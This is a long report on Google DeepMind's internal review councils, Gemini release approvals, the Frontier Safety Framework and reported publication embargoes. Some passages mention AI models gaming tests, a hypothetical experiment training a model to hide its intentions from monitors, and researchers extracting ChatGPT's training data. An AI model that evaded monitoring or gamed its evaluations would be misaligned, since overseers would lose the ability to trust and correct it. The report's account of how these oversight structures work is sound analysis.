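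A paper on the ethics of a technology should take account of work to make it safer, but authors can usually fix such a gap by adding a few paragraphs and references. Google instead wanted the paper withdrawn, and it had a commercial interest in the technology the paper criticised. These facts make it reasonable to suspect that quality was not Google's only concern, but they do not prove it. Reuters could not determine whether the paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review.

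Research managers at Google also seem to have been able to demand the withdrawal of a paper without a decision from any of the ethics bodies. Dean did not mention the AI Principles, the Responsible Innovation team or the Advanced Technology Review Council in his reported reasons.

### What Google changed in 2021

Nearly 6,000 people, including 2,700 Google employees, signed an open letter supporting Gebru. Pichai promised an investigation, according to Fortune (2021). In February 2021 Google reorganised its responsible AI teams under a single executive, Marian Croak (Grant and Bass, 2021, *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*).

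Later that month, managers told research staff at a meeting that they would change the review procedures before July. Reuters' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* drew on a recording of the meeting and reported that the company was trying out a questionnaire to assess a project's risks. Dean admitted that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing" and said he had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules.

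Researchers were still unhappy about the earlier edits. Silicon UK's *Google To Change Review Process Of Scientist Work* reported that on 8 February Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the paper on memorised data, emailed hundreds of colleagues about the changes Google's lawyers had made to it.

At the end of the year, Google reported that it had updated its research review process "to increase consistency and transparency" after "a prominent researcher left". It had also appointed specialists to review certain sensitive departures. But it did not explain in that report how the new process worked, or whether authors could now find out who had reviewed their papers, as Gebru had asked to do.

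### The division of the Responsible Innovation team

In 2022 Google moved the Responsible Innovation team into its Office of Compliance and Integrity, part of the Global Affairs division. The company said this would make governance more centralised. According to Wired, some team members feared they would have to focus more on protecting Google and less on preventing harm to consumers.

Gennai left her post as the team's leader in January 2024, and Google split up her staff of about 30. A spokesperson told Wired that 90% of them had moved to trust and safety, the department that fights abuse of Google's services, and that the other 10% would stay where they were. Trust and safety was also part of Global Affairs. Sara Tangdall, one of the team's most influential ethics specialists, left the company the same month.

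The spokesperson said the change would strengthen the work by bringing it closer to the staff who already reviewed products. That is plausible for products, since trust and safety employees worked on them every day, but it is less obvious how the change would help with research papers, which may have no connection to a product. The spokesperson would not explain how Google would handle AI Principles reviews in future, and some of Wired's sources said nobody had told them either. Three months later, Pichai announced further changes to Google's responsible AI work in *Building for our AI future*.

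### Whether Google DeepMind's papers need Google's approval

The merger brought Google Brain's researchers into the same laboratory as DeepMind's, but Google did not publicly explain which publication rules would apply to them. Wired reported, citing a technical paper from December 2023, that the Responsibility and Safety Council, not the Responsible Innovation team, handled ethics reviews of Google's most advanced models, such as Gemini. Because that arrangement concerned models, it does not establish who would review a Google DeepMind paper, such as one on the faults of a competitor's chatbot.

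Google's general statements do not make clear whether the company-wide review covers Google DeepMind's papers. Google's *AI Governance reviews and operations* says the company assesses "proposals for new AI research and applications" against the Principles. That could include proposals from Google DeepMind, but the wording does not mention finished papers. The leadership reviews described in Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) are for launches of models and applications.

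No public document appears to state whether Google DeepMind's papers need approval from a company-wide body. Google probably still has some say over them, because it owns the laboratory and has reasons to check for trade secrets and legal problems. This is an inference from Google's interests, and the voice-imitation paper supports it only slightly because it was reviewed under the pre-merger arrangements.

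## The council after the merger: members, standards and sister council, 2023 to 2025

The name "Responsibility and Safety Council" came into public use within about six months of the merger. In June 2023, TNW still described "an internal review committee". By late October, Google DeepMind was using the present name in its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), which answered the British government's questions about its safety practices. The company probably renamed the group between those two dates, but the name could be a little older, since TNW may have been describing the group rather than giving its title.

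Google DeepMind told the government that the council had held regular review meetings for more than five years, which means since October 2018 at the latest. Google DeepMind was only six months old at the time, so it must have been counting the meetings of DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee. This is good evidence that the council is the old committee under a new name, and it supports the founding date of 2018 given in the second-hand summary of a profile of Helen King.

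The company's description of the group did change:

| | Institutional Review Committee, as described in 2022 | The council, as described from 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Rotating group of researchers, ethicists, and safety and security specialists | Rotating group of senior leaders |
| Work reviewed | Projects, papers and collaborations | Research, projects and collaborations |
| Standard | DeepMind's Operating Principles | Google's AI Principles |
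| Meetings | Every two weeks | "Regular" |
| Stated powers | Suggesting changes, endorsing release plans | Recommending whether and how work should continue; possibly approving response plans for risky models |

### Who sits on the council

Only the council's two co-chairs are publicly known. Lila Ibrahim is Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, and King runs its responsibility work. King was a senior director in April 2025, when *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) described the council. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page now lists King as a vice president, so the company must have updated the page since then.

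The company describes the other members only in general terms. In 2023 it called them "a rotating set of Google DeepMind senior leaders" and said it had designed the council to represent different teams and functions. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024), a paper by the company's researchers, calls the council a panel of senior experts. TNW published the most recent list of members' professions in June 2023. The list included ethicists, but nothing published since confirms that the council still has any.

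"Leaders" and "experts" could be the same people, since the head of a security research group is both. But if the company did replace specialists with managers, the council's members could assign engineers to fix problems that specialists could only point out. They would also be more likely to have a stake in the work under review, because managers run the teams that do it.

For that reason, it would be useful to know whether members must step aside when their own team's project is under review. The company has not said whether they must, how many members there are, how long they serve, who appoints them or whether any come from outside.

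No public document places Tom Lue or Shane Legg on the Responsibility and Safety Council, though both look like obvious candidates. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) identified Lue as Google DeepMind's general counsel and head of governance, and Legg leads the AGI Safety Council.

### How a case reaches the council

Other staff do a good deal of work on a case before the council sees it. The 2023 reply to the British government gives the fullest account of this work, though it deals mainly with models:

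1. A team proposes to build a model or update an existing one. Staff from the Responsible Development and Innovation team help it work out whether the model could raise ethical or safety problems.
2. If it could, the two teams write a standard document called an Ethics and Safety Assessment. This describes the model's risks and benefits, how they might come about, and what safeguards the developers plan. Staff update it as development continues.
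3. Staff may do further research or consult outside experts, for example on broad social risks that are hard to test for.
4. Leading models also go through a set of tests. Some of these are assurance evaluations, which staff outside the development team run using questions they have kept back from the developers.
5. The council considers the assessment and the test results. It then recommends whether development or release should go ahead, and on what conditions.

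Job notices confirm parts of this account. According to Google DeepMind's notice for an *Emerging Impacts Manager*, the people who present assessments to the council belong to the same Responsible Development and Innovation team. In its June 2026 notice for a *Research Strategist, Emerging Impacts Team*, DeepMind asks for eight years' experience in AI ethics and safety. The person hired would run workshops and consultations with outside experts and "engage early" with the teams that build models.

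Early advice is often easier to follow. If a team plans a model that turns photographs into video, a reviewer might suggest removing pictures of children from the training data. Removing them before training might take a week. After training, the team might have to train the model again, and its managers would have a much stronger reason to resist.

The staff who prepare cases probably have considerable influence over the outcome, because they help decide which models need a formal assessment and busy council members are likely to rely on their description of the risks. They also presumably report to King, directly or through other managers. If so, one of the co-chairs manages the people who present cases to the council. This would make it easier to follow up on the council's advice, but the council would be less likely to hear views that differed from King's.

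It is unclear how some papers would enter this process. For example, if two researchers discover that a competitor's chatbot reveals users' private data, they haven't proposed a model, so nobody has had a reason to write an Ethics and Safety Assessment. Either the council does not normally see such papers, or they reach it by a route the company has not described.

Researchers who want to use a dataset must also send a request to a data team separate from the council. Specialists in ethics, security, law and commercial matters then help check where the data came from and whether its licence allows the proposed use. Google DeepMind describes this step as an approval, but says the council makes recommendations.

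Some cases may go to a higher level. The 2023 reply mentions a Responsible AI Council at Google, where senior executives assess "novel and high-risk issues" in developing and releasing models. Its job sounds much like that of Google's earlier Advanced Technology Review Council, but the company does not say whether one replaced the other, or how a case would pass from Google DeepMind's council to Google's.

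### Research that the council has prompted

The council can start research as well as review it. According to *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations*, part of its role is to "steer and request work" on safety, a role it shares with the AGI Safety Council.

One example in the paper is early multimodal models, which handle images or video as well as text. Reviews of these models revealed a lack of good ways to measure discriminatory bias across combinations of input and output. For instance, a model might describe men and women fairly in text but make unfair guesses about the jobs of people in photographs. The reviews led researchers to work on new tests for models that turn images or video into text.

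Google DeepMind also credits the council with helping bring about SynthID, a tool that adds an invisible watermark to AI-generated images. In both cases the council's involvement led to more research. But the company chose these examples, and it has more reason to publicise a new tool than a project the council advised against.

### How the company has described the council's work

The October 2023 reply contains the strongest general statement of what the council may do. According to the reply, the council can recommend "whether to proceed" with a model, so it can advise a team to stop, and it can propose conditions for continuing a project. The reply does not specify who receives these recommendations or whether that person may reject them.

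Later descriptions of the council are mostly milder. Belias's slides from September 2024 and Dragan and colleagues' post from April 2025 stay close to the website's description of the council as evaluating work and advising teams. *Imagen 3* (2024), a technical report on an image generator, is an exception and describes the council's reviews as a way "to make release decisions".

In December 2025, Isaac and Larter described a more practical role for the council in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (2025). They wrote that it monitors emerging risks, reviews ethics and safety assessments, and implements "relevant technical and policy mitigations". In 2023 the company had said that the teams developing a model worked with others to put these mitigations in place while the council held its sessions. Isaac and Larter do not mention the AI Principles in their description.

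The company wrote each of these statements for a different purpose. That could fully explain why the wording shifts over time from judging projects towards helping with them, even if the council's role did not change. The 2023 reply answered a government's questions about how the company managed risk, while Isaac and Larter gave the council one sentence in a post about a research partnership.

The same caution applies to the word "papers". The company's 2022 list of work reviewed included it, but later versions, which are otherwise similar, say "research" instead. The company may have wanted a broader term that would also cover experiments and unpublished results, in which case the council can still review papers.

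The council may also have stopped reviewing papers as a separate category. The merger brought in many more authors, and senior leaders have little time to read drafts. The procedure described in 2023 also focuses on models and projects. But that is weaker evidence than it seems, because the government had asked about the safety of advanced models and the company had little reason to discuss publication.

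The change of wording therefore shows only that the company no longer explicitly says the council reviews papers. An internal publication policy, or an account by an author whose paper went to the council, would be much better evidence of whether it still does.

### The AGI Safety Council

The AGI Safety Council is newer. Google DeepMind did not include it in its October 2023 account of internal governance, but *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations* cites a 2023 company document when describing it. The council was probably still quite informal in spring 2024. In a job notice titled *AGI Safety Manager*, with a deadline in May 2024, Google DeepMind sought the first "operational hire" to support the council and help define how it worked.

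According to the notice, the council is concerned with three sources of extreme risk. Misalignment means an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Misuse means a person deliberately uses the system to cause harm. Structural risks arise from how many people, companies and AI systems interact, even if none of them does anything obviously wrong. The new manager would write analyses to inform decisions and lead safety reviews of relevant projects.

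This division of labour gives the Responsibility and Safety Council the wider remit. It might consider whether a medical model works equally well for patients of different ethnic groups. The AGI Safety Council would more naturally review an experiment in which researchers train a model to hide its intentions from the people monitoring it. Publishing the experiment could help other laboratories detect such behaviour, but it could also reveal how to produce it.

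Dragan and colleagues write that the AGI Safety Council analyses the risks of AGI and makes "recommendations on safety measures". Legg, who leads the council, co-wrote that post. Two months earlier, version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) had given the council somewhat more authority. It was one of the bodies that might approve a response plan for a risky model, and it would "periodically review the implementation of the Framework". The two accounts are compatible if the council normally gives advice but can also approve response plans under the Framework.

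The company dropped these details in September 2025. Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) provides for regular checks on whether the company is following its own rules, but it refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" and names neither council. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside assessment, gave the company 10% for internal audit, partly because the framework did not identify who carried out these checks or how they would be independent. The AGI Safety Council may still review how the company applies the framework, but outsiders can no longer tell from the document.

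The company usually says that the AGI Safety Council "works closely with" the Responsibility and Safety Council. This means that the two are separate groups that share information or work, but it does not specify whether they have members in common or which one hears a case first. There is also no public rule for an author to consult if the councils disagree about whether a paper is safe.

Dragan and colleagues are slightly more specific, writing that the two groups work together to evaluate AGI "research, projects and collaborations" against the AI Principles. That could mean both councils consider a sensitive paper on AGI. However, the second half of their sentence closely follows the company's standard description of the Responsibility and Safety Council, so they may have joined two stock phrases without meaning to describe a joint procedure.

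### Staff from Google Research

In an April 2024 note to employees, which Google published, Sundar Pichai said that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". These probably included teams that Google had put under Marian Croak in 2021, after the dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper. Pichai also moved the remaining groups that built large models into Google DeepMind.

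The transfer brought more specialists in subjects such as fairness into Google DeepMind, whose work the council reviews. Transferred researchers who study the faults of Google's models could now work more easily with the people who built Gemini, and might get earlier access to new versions. But they had also joined the organisation responsible for Gemini's success, and its leaders had a stake in what they found. Pichai said the changes would create "clearer responsibility and accountability", but he did not mention the council in his note or say who would review the transferred researchers' papers.

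Google Research continued as a separate organisation, working on computing systems, basic machine learning and applied science. Pichai expected it to keep collaborating with Google DeepMind. The council's remit covers "Google DeepMind's research", which seems to exclude a paper written entirely by Google Research scientists. A paper with authors from both organisations might count as a collaboration, but neither organisation appears to have explained whose rules would apply.

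### Google's AI Principles as the standard

The council judges work by different rules than the old committee did. DeepMind's Operating Principles were still current in June 2023, but by October Google DeepMind was telling the British government that Google's AI Principles "guide which projects Google DeepMind will and will not pursue".

At first this probably made little difference to the council's decisions, because the two sets of rules were similar. The more important difference was that DeepMind could no longer change the rules itself. It had written and revised the Operating Principles, but the AI Principles belonged to its parent company.

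In February 2025, Google rewrote its AI Principles and removed the list of applications it would not pursue, including its explicit pledges on weapons and surveillance. The new version relies on more general commitments, such as proceeding where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, and using human oversight to keep AI in line with international law and human rights. Google later said the update reflected its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks". Hassabis was one of the two executives who announced the change, so it had public support from DeepMind's leadership.

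The company's description of its governance changed too. Belias's September 2024 slides list "pledges against using our technologies for lethal autonomous weapons" alongside the two councils. The current *Responsibility & Safety* page describes the councils in almost the same words but omits that line. The omission makes a pledge the company has already signed less prominent, but does not cancel it.

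A fixed exclusion helps a reviewer because it can settle an argument early. Suppose a team wants to work with a camera manufacturer on software that tracks individuals through a city. Under the old Principles, a council member could object that this was forbidden surveillance, however profitable or scientifically interesting. Under the new ones, the member must persuade colleagues that the harm outweighs the benefits, which is harder when those who disagree are more senior or know the technology better.

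The old rules still required judgement, however. Google had excluded only surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and a team could argue that its project respected those norms. Under the new Principles, a council member can still oppose a project as too dangerous.

The revision probably affects collaborations and projects more than papers. Google's exclusions had applied to designing and deploying AI, so they did not directly forbid publishing a study of how well existing software recognises faces, for example. But a project that the old rules would have stopped may now go ahead and produce results, and Google DeepMind will then have to decide how much to publish.

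## The council's part in Gemini releases, and who approves them, 2023 to early 2026

Google DeepMind has published more about the council's work on Gemini than about anything else the council does. When the company launches a major family of models, it publishes a technical report on how it built and tested them. Its Gemini reports of December 2023 and July 2025 describe which documents and test results the council reviewed, and at what stage.

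### The first Gemini models

Google DeepMind introduced Gemini 1.0 in December 2023, eight months after the merger. During development, staff wrote impact assessments, which describe how a model could benefit or harm people. The assessments covered factual accuracy, child safety, harmful content, cybersecurity, biological risks and fair representation of different groups. Staff updated them as the models changed.

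The company also wrote policies on what Gemini should not produce, and used them to judge whether a model was ready to launch. If a test revealed a fault, the developers tried to fix it and repeated the test. After the reviews, staff wrote a model card (a standard summary of a model's performance and limits) for "each approved Gemini model". The company did not identify who approved the models.

The council commented on the assessments, policies, tests and safeguards. It also set "specific evaluation targets" in important areas such as child safety. These targets can affect a release even if the council has no vote on it. If the target were to refuse 99% of a certain kind of dangerous request, for example, the developers of a model that refused only 95% would have a reason to keep working. But the company did not publish the targets or explain whether managers could release a model that missed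 one. In 2025 it credited its child safety thresholds to expert teams, without mentioning the council.

The December 2023 report also contains the clearest statement that the council reviewed papers after the merger. In it, Google DeepMind described the council as an interdisciplinary group that "evaluates Google DeepMind's projects, papers and collaborations" against Google's AI Principles. The wording closely follows the 2022 description of the Institutional Review Committee, so Google DeepMind may have reused an old sentence. But it updated the group's name and the rules the group applied, which makes it less likely that it left "papers" in by accident.

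The council's remit apparently still included papers in late 2023, although most of the company's other descriptions of it since the merger use the word "research" instead of "papers". The company did not say whether authors needed the council's agreement.

### How assurance evaluations work

The council's main evidence about a finished model comes from assurance evaluations. They are one of several kinds of test:

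| Kind of test | Who runs it | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Development evaluation | The team building the model | Improving the model during training |
| Assurance evaluation | Employees outside that team | Reviewing the model and deciding on its release |
| Red teaming | Specialist employees who attack the model | Finding weaknesses that an attacker could use |
| External evaluation | Independent groups | Finding problems that the company has missed |

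The employees who run assurance evaluations keep their questions from the developers, because a model can learn to pass a particular test. Suppose the testers use 200 questions and find that a model gives dangerous advice about mixing household chemicals. If the developers saw those questions, they could train the model to refuse them, and its score would rise even if it still answered the same questions when they were reworded. The testers therefore share only general findings, such as that the model is weak on chemical safety.

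A later, expanded version of the Gemini 1.0 report explains how the company wrote the questions. For text, a language model generated them in 12 languages from examples that human testers had collected and checked. Staff filtered and rewrote the results, then divided them into a development set and an assurance set. For images, experienced content moderators found pictures and wrote provocative questions about them, and people judged the model's answers.

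Two sets of questions from the same collection will probably resemble each other, and both will miss any kind of request that nobody thought to include. External evaluations can help, because the outside groups that tested Gemini Ultra, the largest of the first models, designed their own tests and wrote their reports independently of Google. They could only put questions to the model, however, and had no access to its weights. Google says it periodically passes the results of such evaluations to its "governance groups", which presumably include the council.

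The company ran its content safety tests without the filters that a product would add. Council members who read the results therefore learned about the model itself, and a poor score did not necessarily mean the finished chatbot would be unsafe. Staff who later reviewed the chatbot could take its filters into account.

The council also helps shape the tests, according to *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*. This should help it get the information it needs, but if the council overlooks a risk, the test results may omit it too.

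### The council's review of Gemini 2.5

By July 2025, Google DeepMind was describing two stages of council review for a model. Early in development, the council considers ethics and safety assessments of "novel model capabilities" and gives the developers guidance. Once the model is ready for release, the council reviews the results of the assurance evaluations and "informs release decisions". For example, if a model could hold spoken conversations for the first time, the council might first ask how it would respond to a distressed child, and before release could check how often it had responded badly.

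The company reported that the Gemini 2.5 models met or improved on its launch thresholds for child safety. For most kinds of input and output, they also broke its content rules less often than earlier Gemini models. They still did relatively badly when answering questions about images, and they broke the rules slightly more often when testers could see the models' written reasoning.

In tests for unfair bias, testers showed the models pictures of people and asked questions the pictures could not answer, such as how educated someone was. The models guessed less often than the Gemini 1.5 models had, but were more likely to guess about people with lighter skin than about people with darker skin.

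The company gave these findings to the teams building products, so that they could add protections such as filters. It also reported the results to the council "as part of model release review" but did not describe the council's response. Google released the models, so the council may have supported the release, asked for conditions that the developers met, or objected and been overruled.

Google described the council's role similarly in its filing to the OECD, which collects reports on how AI companies follow a G7 code of conduct. Google (2025) called the council (RSC) "Google DeepMind's governance body" and wrote that "RSC decisions inform releases". The word "decisions" suggests that the council's members reach a collective view rather than only exchange comments. But if those decisions only "inform" a release, someone else presumably makes the final choice.

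The two descriptions share so much wording that they should count as one company statement. They are also less forceful than the 2024 report on Imagen 3, in which the company treated the council's reviews as a way of making release decisions. The council may have had more say over Imagen 3 than over Gemini, or the company may have worded the Imagen 3 report less carefully.

The Google filing also shows that the company can release a model in stages. It starts with internal tests, then gives the model to trusted outside testers, and then opens it to a small share of users. It also expands gradually to new countries and languages. The council could therefore influence a release without stopping it, for example by recommending a longer period with trusted testers. Google does not say whether the council reviews each stage.

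### Approval under the Frontier Safety Framework

The most severe risks are handled separately, under the Frontier Safety Framework. The company defines critical capability levels, at which a model without suitable safeguards could pose a significant risk of severe harm. It sets alert thresholds well below these levels, so that a model under the threshold is unlikely to reach the critical level before the next round of tests.

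Google DeepMind tested how well Gemini 2.5 Pro could carry out cyberattacks on its own. The model solved 74 of 76 easy challenges, 11 of 13 medium ones and one of 13 hard ones. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level for autonomous attacks. The company also tested whether the model could help someone make biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It found that the model produced detailed technical knowledge but could not consistently get a user through the hardest stages.

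According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, when a model reaches a critical level for misuse, developers first prepare and improve its safeguards. They then write a safety case, a formal argument that the safeguards have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. An "appropriate corporate governance body" must approve the case before the model becomes generally available.

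Because the model needs this approval, refusing it can stop a general release, but this power may not apply to a limited release. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Google chose to limit access to its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, and withhold it from the public for the time being.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* lists four versions of the Framework. The first, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024). The company has since become less specific about who gives approval. It named the council as one possible approver in version 2.0 but names no council in versions 3.0 and 3.1, the newest.

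With version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) also said that its risk assessments would include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". Someone therefore has to decide whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. This is a more definite decision than reviewing test results, but version 3.0 no longer names the councils that might make it.

Google DeepMind added a section on governance in version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the section "thin" and finds that the Framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to anyone outside the company. Outside accountability matters because Google DeepMind both writes the standard and judges whether its own models meet it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies that have published such a policy.

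The Framework may leave out the names of committees because a general phrase remains accurate when a company reorganises, while a named council may be renamed or lose its role. Google DeepMind may also have moved approval from the councils to another body during 2025. The Framework does not show which explanation is right, but two months before version 3.1, Google had named a body that approves model releases.

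### The Launch Review forum

Google's February 2026 *Progress Report* names the Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. This is the most direct public statement about who authorises a Gemini model, and it fits the company's earlier descriptions of the council. If the council informs release decisions, managers could be making them in the Launch Review forum.

The likely sequence is that staff complete the assurance evaluations, the council considers the results and gives its view, and the forum approves or refuses the release. This is inferred from separate documents, because Google has not published the sequence in one place. The company may have changed its process between July 2025 and February 2026, and it has not said when it created the forum.

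The *Progress Report* does not mention the Responsibility and Safety Council, but other evidence suggests that the council still meets and has a role in releases. Google was still describing the council's reviews in December 2025, and in June 2026 it advertised a job that involved presenting assessments to the council. Google DeepMind also still describes the council on its website.

Google's list of governance forums in the *Progress Report* omits the AGI Safety Council as well as the Responsibility and Safety Council. The report covers all of Google, including its work on floods, eye disease and web browsers, and describes the forums in only one paragraph, so an advisory group within one laboratory could easily have seemed too minor to include. The omission is therefore weak evidence that the Responsibility and Safety Council had lost influence, though it is consistent with the view that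 the council does not have the final say on releases.

In its case study of Gemini 3 in the same report, Google also does not identify which people or committee concluded that the model was safe to release. The company tested the model against its Framework, gave the UK AI Security Institute early access, and obtained assessments from independent evaluators such as Apollo Research. It then published a report on why it "ultimately deemed it safe to deploy".

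Google also lists a more senior body, the AGI Futures Council, among its governance forums, but it has a different role. Its senior managers and directors advise on subjects such as sharing the benefits of AGI, safety and security priorities, ambitious scientific projects and international standards.

Some members of the AGI Futures Council probably have the power to stop almost any release. The council itself, however, advises on long-term questions, and Google does not describe it as reviewing individual models or papers. If it recommended more spending on safety research, the board would still have to decide whether to fund it. A director who sits on both bodies could help decide whether to accept a recommendation they had helped write.

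### Product leaders and the decision to launch

Google has not published a list of the Launch Review forum's members, or said who chairs it or whether its decisions must be unanimous. Google describes the forum as belonging to Google DeepMind, so most members are probably managers there. At least one probably has some responsibility for products, since a delay to a Gemini model can affect the Google products built on it.

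Koray Kavukcuoglu is an obvious candidate for membership of the Launch Review forum, but this is only a guess based on his job, as no public document lists him as a member. He became Google's chief AI architect in 2025, and he co-wrote DeepMind's 2022 account of the AlphaFold decision.

*How can Gemini turn the tide?*, an article on the investment platform Longport, describes a change in how Google builds models that could affect the council. From Gemini 3 onwards, product managers reportedly help design a model's tasks from the first day of training, while engineers work on making it cheaper to run. The company also builds its security policies into training instead of adding fixes just before launch. The article is an enthusiastic account of Google's recovery against its competitors, so these claims need better confirmation.

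If the account is accurate, the council's early reviews would matter more. A council member who wanted a model to refuse certain medical questions could say so while developers were still designing its training. But product managers would also be involved by then, and might already be planning a feature that needed the model to answer them. At the end of development, the council would be advising on a model that several parts of Google had spent months preparing to use.

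The membership of the Launch Review forum would matter most in such a case. Suppose the assurance evaluations showed, a week before a planned launch, that a model gave unsafe advice to teenagers. A forum of safety specialists might delay the launch until the developers fixed the problem. Product managers might prefer to launch on time and rely on a filter, which could be reasonable if the filter worked well. Outsiders do not know who sits on the forum, so they cannot judge how much weight it would give the council's concerns.

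### Why model releases do not settle who decides on papers

The evidence on Gemini fairly clearly indicates that the council reviews assessments and test results, may set targets, and gives its view before a release, but that another body approves the release. The main evidence against this is the description of Imagen 3 and the council's possible power to approve response plans under version 2.0 of the Framework.

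Even if the council only advises on Gemini releases, it may have the final say on research papers. Senior managers may want control over model launches because so much money depends on them. A paper on how to detect hidden goals in a small experimental model would rarely get the same attention, so managers might let the council decide whether the authors can publish it.

The Launch Review forum is unlikely to fill this gap, because Google describes it as approving model releases and many papers don't involve one. For example, a study of how people react to chatbots might use only products already on the market. There would be no launch for the forum to approve, but the findings could still embarrass Google or help a fraudster.

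The OECD also asks companies how they share research on managing risk. Google answered that it had published more than 300 papers on responsible AI and gave several examples. It did not mention any review before publication, but the OECD had not asked about internal approval, so the omission is not evidence that the company lacks such a review.

Google can also release a model before publishing its safety information. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Gemini 2.5 Pro was already available without a model card, although the company had promised governments that it would publish information about its models' abilities and limits. A spokesperson said the company had run assurance evaluations before the release. In August, Nolan (2025) reported that 60 UK lawmakers had signed an open letter accusing the company of violating its safety commitments.

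Google DeepMind says the council received the assurance results for Gemini 2.5 as part of the release review, so the council probably saw them well before the public did. The company has not said whether the council had any say in when to publish them. The model card came out after the release, so either the council did not ask for it to come out first, or whoever approved the release did not wait for it.

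## Papers delayed, blocked or published with details withheld, 2023 to 2026

Google and Google DeepMind have reportedly delayed or blocked some papers since 2023, mostly for commercial reasons. The researchers who described these cases blamed managers, and press accounts of the cases do not mention the council. Google DeepMind has said that the council gave feedback on one research release, the biology model AlphaFold 3. No known public report describes the council blocking a paper or requiring changes to one.

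### Products before papers, 2023

At a meeting in February 2023, two months before the merger, Jeff Dean told Google's research division to publish papers only after Google had turned the work into products. Two people who knew about the meeting described it to the Washington Post, which reported it that May in *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*.

Dean gave a commercial reason. He told staff that OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT about three months earlier, had kept up with Google by reading its papers. ChatGPT was built on the Transformer, which Google had introduced in one of those papers.

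Many employees watching the meeting welcomed the change, and one told the Post that OpenAI "was beating us at our own game". Others feared that competitors would publish the same discoveries first, or that managers would use the extra approval to bury controversial papers like the one Timnit Gebru co-wrote in 2020. The second fear had some basis, because a manager who disliked a paper's conclusions could now hold it back by saying the product wasn't ready.

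Researchers working on language models had faced stricter rules since December 2022, when executives declared a "Code Red" over ChatGPT. According to one former researcher, getting a paper approved could require repeated, intense reviews with senior staff.

The council almost certainly had no part in Dean's decision, because its predecessor reviewed DeepMind's work and Dean was addressing a different division. Google's company-wide ethics review doesn't seem to have been responsible either. Google spokesperson Brian Gabriel told the Post that the company had set up its review process in 2018 and still applied it to "AI-based technologies we launch externally", which means products rather than papers.

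It is unclear whether Dean's rule survived the merger. By 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind were describing a different arrangement, in which some papers had to wait a fixed period whether or not Google had a product to launch.

### The six-month embargo, reported in 2025

The Financial Times reported on 1 April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026) says the company had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Investing.com's summary, *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), adds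 that authors needed several approvals before they could publish.

Some papers never came out. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, these included papers with sensitive information about Gemini and comparisons that made it look worse than its competitors. All of these articles retell the Financial Times story, so they count as one press report, though it draws on an unusually large number of inside sources.

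These restrictions look commercially motivated. A six-month delay gives Google time to build a new technique into Gemini before others copy it, but does little to make a dangerous method safer unless somebody uses the time to build a defence.

The company also held back research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. ITdaily reported that the company blocked some work on the vulnerabilities of other AI systems because it did not want to seem "hostile". If so, managers were protecting Google's relations with a competitor, or perhaps trying to keep the two companies from publishing each other's faults in retaliation.

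Responsible disclosure would have been a less drastic remedy for a reviewer worried about danger. Researchers privately tell the affected company about the fault, allow time for a fix, and then publish. Google DeepMind's researchers had already done this with ChatGPT. On 30 August 2023 they told OpenAI that they could make the chatbot output some of its training text, and OpenAI issued a patch. They published their paper on 28 November, 90 days after the warning. SC Media's *What can you get for $200?* quoted them as saying they believed it was "now safe to share this finding".

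In 2023, seven months after the merger, Google DeepMind let its researchers publish a paper on a serious weakness in ChatGPT. The paper it reportedly blocked was a different one, and neither its date nor its contents are public. Managers may have become stricter after 2023, or they may have considered the blocked paper more sensitive. It is also unclear who approved the timing of the 2023 paper. The researchers may have followed the computer security custom of waiting, often 90 days, before publishing a flaw.

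DeepMind told the Financial Times that it remained committed to publishing research. According to Nolan, the company said it was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. ITdaily reported that DeepMind acknowledged the policy change.

ITdaily says DeepMind's management imposed the embargoes, but none of these accounts identifies the people who gave or refused approval. Some of those managers may also sit on the council, because its members are senior leaders. But a head of research who delays a paper to protect Gemini is acting as a manager, not on behalf of the council, even if they are a member of it.

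### Nicholas Carlini's account

Nicholas Carlini, the security researcher who had complained in 2021 about lawyers' changes to his paper on memorised data, left Google DeepMind in March 2025, a few weeks before the Financial Times story. He had worked for Google for seven years, first at Google Brain. He wrote in *Career Update* (2025) that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" since he joined.

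Carlini blamed DeepMind's leadership and praised the managers he worked with day to day. He thought that research on security flaws should be open by default, and that scientific papers should not be promotional like press releases or hedged like legal briefs. He wrote that the leaders did not share these beliefs. This suggests that some of the disputes were about how a paper described a flaw, as well as whether it could be published, although Carlini chose not to make the details of his complaints public.

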